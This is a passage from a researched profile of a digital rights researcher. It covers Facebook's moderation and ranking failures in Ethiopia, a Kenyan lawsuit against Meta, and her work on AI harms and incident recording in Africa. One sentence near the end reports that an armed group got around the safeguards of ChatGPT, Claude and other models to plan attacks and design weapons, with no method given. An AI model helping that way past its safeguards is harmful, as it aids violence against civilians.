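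Even 25 moderators would mean one for every 400,000 users, if Taye's user figure was right. Ndegwa and Smith wrote that less than 10% of the population used Facebook, which is roughly consistent with her figure. Tekle also said that until November 2021, a year into the war, none of the moderators spoke Tigrinya, so posts in that language were judged by people who could not read them.

She also said that Facebook outsourced the work to places like Nairobi, where moderators worked more than eight hours a day for very little pay. Meareg and Tekle added that moderators had only seconds to judge a post, faced penalties for mistakes and got too little psychological support. Moderators have made similar allegations themselves. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, had already sued Meta and its contractor Sama in Kenya, and 30 others later sought 3.6 billion shillings, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta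 moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Poor working conditions matter because rushed and exhausted moderators make more mistakes. Hiring more moderators would solve only part of the problem. Better software would also be only a partial solution, because it still passes doubtful posts to people.

### Ranking and money

Taye also argued that Facebook's ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order, helped spread hateful posts. Since 2018 it had favoured "meaningful social interactions", moving a post up if it predicted that people would comment on, share or react to it. Hateful posts provoke many comments, including from people who object to them, so the software shows them to more people, who comment in turn. Taye said that Facebook profited from this because it sells advertising and earns more the longer people stay.

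Much of the evidence comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who photographed over 10,000 internal documents on her screen, according to the Mail & Guardian. According to Tekle's summary of her disclosures, Facebook knew that outrage and misinformation were more likely to go viral under this system and knew how to reduce the effect. It tried a modified version in India and Myanmar, with good results, but refused safety changes that would have cut interactions significantly. Tekle was suing the company when he wrote this, though Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has confirmed that the documents are genuine.

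The evidence for Ethiopia itself is weaker. Amnesty International (2023) concluded that Facebook's algorithms had amplified harmful content against Tigrayans, but Amnesty employs Tekle and is taking part in the lawsuit. Taye's own statement that the algorithm "prioritizes and recommends inciteful, hateful, and dangerous content" repeats the petition almost word for word, so it adds no separate evidence. The post about the professor soon had 135 likes, 40 comments and 11 shares, few for a page with 50,000 followers. It could have endangered him even if the algorithm had not promoted it, because the people who might harm him lived nearby.

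Ndegwa and Smith wrote that Meta was showing posts to fewer people in Ethiopia if the posts had already passed through a chain of two or more shares, or if the company's software rated them as probably hate speech. This was close to what the signatories of the open letter had asked for. Meta did not publish figures on how well these measures worked.

Taye attributed Facebook's inaction in Ethiopia to money and power. She said the company would hire moderators only for languages that earned it money. The European Union could summon Zuckerberg to Brussels, and the US Congress could make the company testify, but Ethiopians had no such power. Taye said she had been warning Facebook about violence in Ethiopia since 2017 or 2018, and she attributed its failure to act partly to racism.

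The leaked budget is consistent with the part of her account about money. According to Tekle, Facebook devoted 87% of its spending on misinformation to the United States, which had less than a tenth of its daily users, though the figure does not cover hate speech. The budget cannot show racism, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably spend in much the same way. Facebook had also put Ethiopia in its top priority tier because of the risk of conflict, which complicates her account. But the audit that found no detection in Amharic or Oromo came later, so the ranking had evidently not brought much protection by then.

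When asked whether there had been meaningful progress, she answered "Yes and maybe". She said that Meta had made a few investments, but that they were small compared with its profits.

### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional litigation group, filed their petition against Meta at the High Court in Nairobi on 14 December 2022. They sued in Kenya because moderators there handled posts from much of Africa, including posts in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. Tekle also lives in Kenya, and says that posts calling him a TPLF agent have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

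Taye described the case as something "we're actually litigating", but the petition does not list her as a petitioner or as one of the seven interested parties, which include Amnesty International, Global Witness and the Law Society of Kenya. She hoped the sum at stake would get the attention of Meta's investors and bring "some real change".

The petitioners want Meta to stop its algorithm promoting hateful and dangerous content and to improve its moderation. According to the Tanzanian outlet Mwananchi, they also asked for 200 billion Kenyan shillings, about $1.6 billion at the time, for victims of hate and violence spread on Facebook, and another 50 billion for users in Kenya to whom Facebook had shown paid posts containing incitement or hate speech. News reports convert these sums differently, with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism giving £2 billion and allAfrica's *Kenya* $2.4 billion.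 The WNYC presenter described a "$2 million fund", which is far too low.

Meta applied in September 2023 to have the case thrown out, as recorded in the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The company argued that it had no employees in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to harm suffered abroad, and that Facebook's terms of service sent disputes to American courts.

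The court rejected the application on 3 April 2025. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), the court held that the petition concerned basic rights and went beyond a contract dispute, and that only a trial could settle how far Meta's conduct was connected to Kenya. It sent the case to the Chief Justice, who was to appoint at least three judges to hear it. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had done wrong. Meta then asked for permission to appeal, Amnesty International USA reported.

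Almost four years after the filing, the two sides were still arguing about what evidence the court should see. The petitioners had applied to add new material, and Gathimba reported that the court would hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026.

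## Research on surveillance, digital identity and AI in Africa, 2020 onwards

While pressing governments and phone companies over shutdowns, Taye co-hosted *Terms and Conditions*, a podcast on digital rights in Africa, with Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan civic technology group Pollicy. Much of the podcast was about what can happen to internet users once governments and companies hold their data.

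### The podcast

In the first season, which came out before the pandemic, the writer Nanjala Nyabola discussed why Kenya had kept the internet on during its most recent elections. In another episode, Bernard Wanyama, an information security expert, and Linet Kwamboka, who founded a data company in Kenya, sometimes disagreed about how to protect personal data. The hosts asked whether African countries could properly enforce their privacy laws.

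The second season of *Terms&Conditions* opened in about May 2020 with an episode on "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix problems whose causes are social or political. In their summary of the episode, Taye and Iyer (2020) accused governments of killing citizens in the name of protecting them from COVID-19 and of defrauding relief funds. They added that governments had introduced many "tech solutions" (their quotation marks). The summary does not name a government or a product.

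The next episode was about digital ID systems, which identify people through electronic records, often including fingerprints. The hosts asked whether everyone would qualify for a digital ID, whether countries need these systems, whether data protection is enough of a safeguard, and why refugees burn their fingerprints. They linked to a report by the consultancy McKinsey that presents digital identification as a key to inclusive growth.

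Data protection addresses only some of these questions. A law can punish an official who leaks records, but it does not help people who cannot enrol because they have no birth certificate. Leaked fingerprints are worse than a leaked password because they cannot be replaced. Refugees may have most to fear from accurate identification, if a match allows a government to send them back to the country where they first registered.

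An episode on government surveillance in Ethiopia, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda followed on 22 July 2020. Taye and Iyer set out to discuss the mass installation of security cameras in Kampala, a case Nigerian lawyers had brought against their communications regulator, and a ruling that South Africa's RICA law was unconstitutional. They also asked "why Kagame is hacking WhatsApp", treating an accusation against Rwanda's president as established fact.

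RICA governs when the South African state may intercept calls and messages. The High Court struck down parts of it in 2019, partly because the state never had to tell people afterwards that it had spied on them, and the Constitutional Court largely agreed in 2021. The courts objected to missing safeguards but did not forbid interception. The surveillance episode was still the newest on the podcast's page in April 2024.

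### Posts after Access Now

By January 2022 Taye was a senior advisor at Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media in about 100 countries. She advised on subjects including free expression, data protection, surveillance and digital identity, according to Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Governance biographies*. In April 2022 she disclosed to Invest in Open Infrastructure that she was also consulting for the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that studies bias in AI.

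By July 2023 she was Research Manager at One Project, a nonprofit that works on new forms of governance and economics. The biographies page still listed her at Internews that December, but it was probably out of date.

Invest in Open Infrastructure works on how to pay for the shared software and systems that researchers depend on. Its *IOI announces new Steering Committee members* lists her among eight people who joined its main governing body. She was still a member in February 2024, but the organization now lists her as a former one. While at Internews, she also sat on the advisory boards of Access Now, her former employer, and the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against censorship and surveillance. She has since left the Open Technology Fund's board, according to its *Former Advisory Council*.

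Her most recent known publication is *No Escape* (December 2024), a report from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which lists it under her name. The report covers digital transnational repression, in which governments use technology to threaten or silence critics who have moved abroad. *No Escape* examines the role of gender and sexuality in such attacks, using the experiences of 85 women human rights defenders from 24 countries, living in 23 host countries.

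### From AI at the Margins to The AI Harm Pipeline

Taye began her main AI project as a 2022-23 practitioner fellow at Stanford University, on a fellowship run by the university's Digital Civil Society Lab and its centre for the study of race and ethnicity. Stanford PACS's *Digital Civil Society Lab Announces 2022-23 Cohort of Practitioner Fellows* (2022) describes her original plan, titled AI at the Margins, to build a public database of the AI tools that governments and companies use in African countries and to study the effects of selected ones.

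A database of this kind would include a system whether or not anyone had complained about it. This is useful because people can hardly challenge a decision if they do not know that software shaped it. But governments and companies often have little reason to disclose what they use, and a list goes out of date as they replace products.

By June 2023, when the fellows presented their work, the project had become The AI Harm Pipeline. According to Stanford PACS's *2022-23 Practitioner Fellows Final Showcase* (2023), Taye still planned to build the database but now also wanted to record harms people had reported across Africa. She would interview people who enter data, people managed by automated systems and people harmed by content moderation. The project would also recommend improvements to current and future systems and present the stories of those affected in a series of exhibitions.

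The three groups encounter an automated system at different points. A clerk or data labeller might be badly paid to prepare its data. A driver might lose income when an app changes the fares, and a moderation filter might leave up a threat, as Taye believed happened on Facebook in Ethiopia. Interviews can uncover harms like these, which a list of products would miss, but they work less well for people who never learn that software affected them.

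The new plan also required much more work. At the showcase, some other fellows had results to report. Evelyn Mei's team had collected more than 4,500 pieces of news coverage on racial unrest and violence, and Anika Collier Navaroli had interviewed six Black Americans who worked in trust and safety at technology companies. Stanford PACS described the database and exhibitions in Taye's project as still to come. The database, exhibitions and case studies do not seem to have appeared since under either title.

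### How a risk score fails in a new population

Taye's idea for the project came from her experience of Kenya's health system. According to Stanford PACS, tools used there to assess the risk of serious illnesses relied on data and methods that did not fit the population they served. The account does not name the tools, so readers cannot check how badly they performed, but the general problem is easy to demonstrate.

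A hypothetical tool flags patients as high-risk if a certain blood measurement is above 50. Its developers set that cutoff using data from 1,000 people in one country, 100 of whom had the illness. A hospital in another country uses the tool on 1,000 patients. Again 100 are ill, but in this population the illness often develops at lower readings.

| Invented example | Where developers built the tool | Where the hospital uses it |
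|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Ill people among those not flagged | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 60 of 870 (6.9%) |
| People classified correctly | 890 of 1,000 (89%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

The software runs as its developers intended. If it gives everyone below the cutoff a risk of 2.4%, the figure is right in the first country, but in the second the true risk is almost three times as high. The tool now misses 60 ill people where it used to miss 20.

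A hospital that checked only overall accuracy might not notice, because accuracy falls by just four percentage points. The fall is small because most patients are healthy, and the tool still classifies them as well as before. To find the problem, the hospital would have to follow up the patients the tool didn't flag and see how many turned out to be ill.

The tool could also flag many healthy people in the second country if their readings were naturally higher, putting them through needless tests and worry. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of the ill people in the invented hospital, but would probably flag more healthy people too. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each illness caught, and needs local data to decide well.

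### Who answers for a wrong decision

Taye drew a similar conclusion from her fellowship. She said "it's always the humans behind the scenes that are making the decisions", even though people may blame the technology, and that those humans have to be accountable. She added that the harm always falls on the most vulnerable, "the people that don't have an alternative".

The invented hospital example supports her point. The developers picked the cutoff, and a manager bought the tool without testing it on local patients. A patient who can pay for a second opinion may escape the consequences, but one who depends on that hospital probably cannot.

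It is harder to decide which of these people should answer for a missed illness. Taye spoke of "so many layers" and did not say how to divide the responsibility among them. The developers could say they never tested the tool for that country, and the manager could say the developers sold it as reliable. A doctor who followed the score may have had no way to know it was wrong. Unless the rules settle in advance who must test a system where it will be used, each of these people can plausibly blame another.

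Liz Orembo, a researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa who is helping to draft Kenya's AI policy, puts more weight on institutions. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes what a model is capable of, such as helping with a cyberattack, from what happens when an institution uses it. A model can pass every safety test and still do harm in a country with different languages, records and public services. Orembo's examples include credit scores that shut informal workers out of loans, digital ID programmes that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and automated welfare systems with no way to appeal. Orembo also notes that a UN scientific panel pointed to machine translations that gave "insecticides" for "antibiotics".

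Orembo also argues that transparency reports and voluntary promises work only where courts, regulators and the press can act on what is disclosed. This is a problem for Taye's approach as well as the companies'. A public database could show that a ministry uses a faulty score, but a patient would still need someone with the power to make the ministry stop. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union to pool scarce experts and test imported systems in African conditions.

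Taye wanted the people affected to have some control over the process, and she hoped the project would help them tell their stories and "decide how to engage with the public". In 2017 she had complained that foreign funders wore communities out by collecting their stories and then moved on. Letting people choose how to appear would avoid part of that problem, but they would still gain little if nobody acted on what they said.

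### Recording AI incidents in Africa

Other organisations keep public records of harm from AI, but these contain few cases from African countries. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, examined two of these records for the period February 2020 to July 2026. African incidents averaged about 1.3% of those in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population.

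Part of the gap may be real, because people and institutions in many African countries have used less AI. But Iradukunda argues that many harms go unrecorded. Both databases rely on incidents that have become public, and few people in Africa monitor AI harms. Most of the African cases are deepfakes, scams and other fraud or false information, which are relatively easy to discover because someone sees the fake or loses money. Nobody would report the 60 missed patients in the invented hospital until someone compared their scores with their later diagnoses.

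Iradukunda, writing on the AI Incident Database's own blog, does not blame the databases, and notes that the AI Incident Database scans African news outlets and fact-checking services. That may help explain why its African share is about three times the OECD monitor's. It also suggests that the share depends partly on where a database's compilers look.

Iradukunda calls on local researchers, journalists and civil society groups to document and submit incidents, and on African governments to pay for national monitoring. Orembo similarly thinks civil society groups often come across such harms long before they enter any formal record. Neither mentions Taye's project, though both call for the kind of local evidence she had planned to collect.

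Their reasons for wanting it differ somewhat from hers. Iradukunda stresses that African incidents can warn the rest of the world, and cites a July 2026 report that the armed group Boko Haram had got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and other widely available models to plan attacks and design weapons. Governments elsewhere have an obvious interest in knowing about that, but less at stake in a Kenyan risk score that does not suit Kenyan patients. A record built mainly around global danger could therefore still leave out cases like the Kenyan one.

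In *How Veo-3 and Similar AI Systems Harm Women and Girls* (Pulitzer Center, 2026), the reporter Ermias Mulugeta Alem is investigating how people in Ethiopia use Veo-3, Google's video generator, to make degrading and misleading videos of women and girls.
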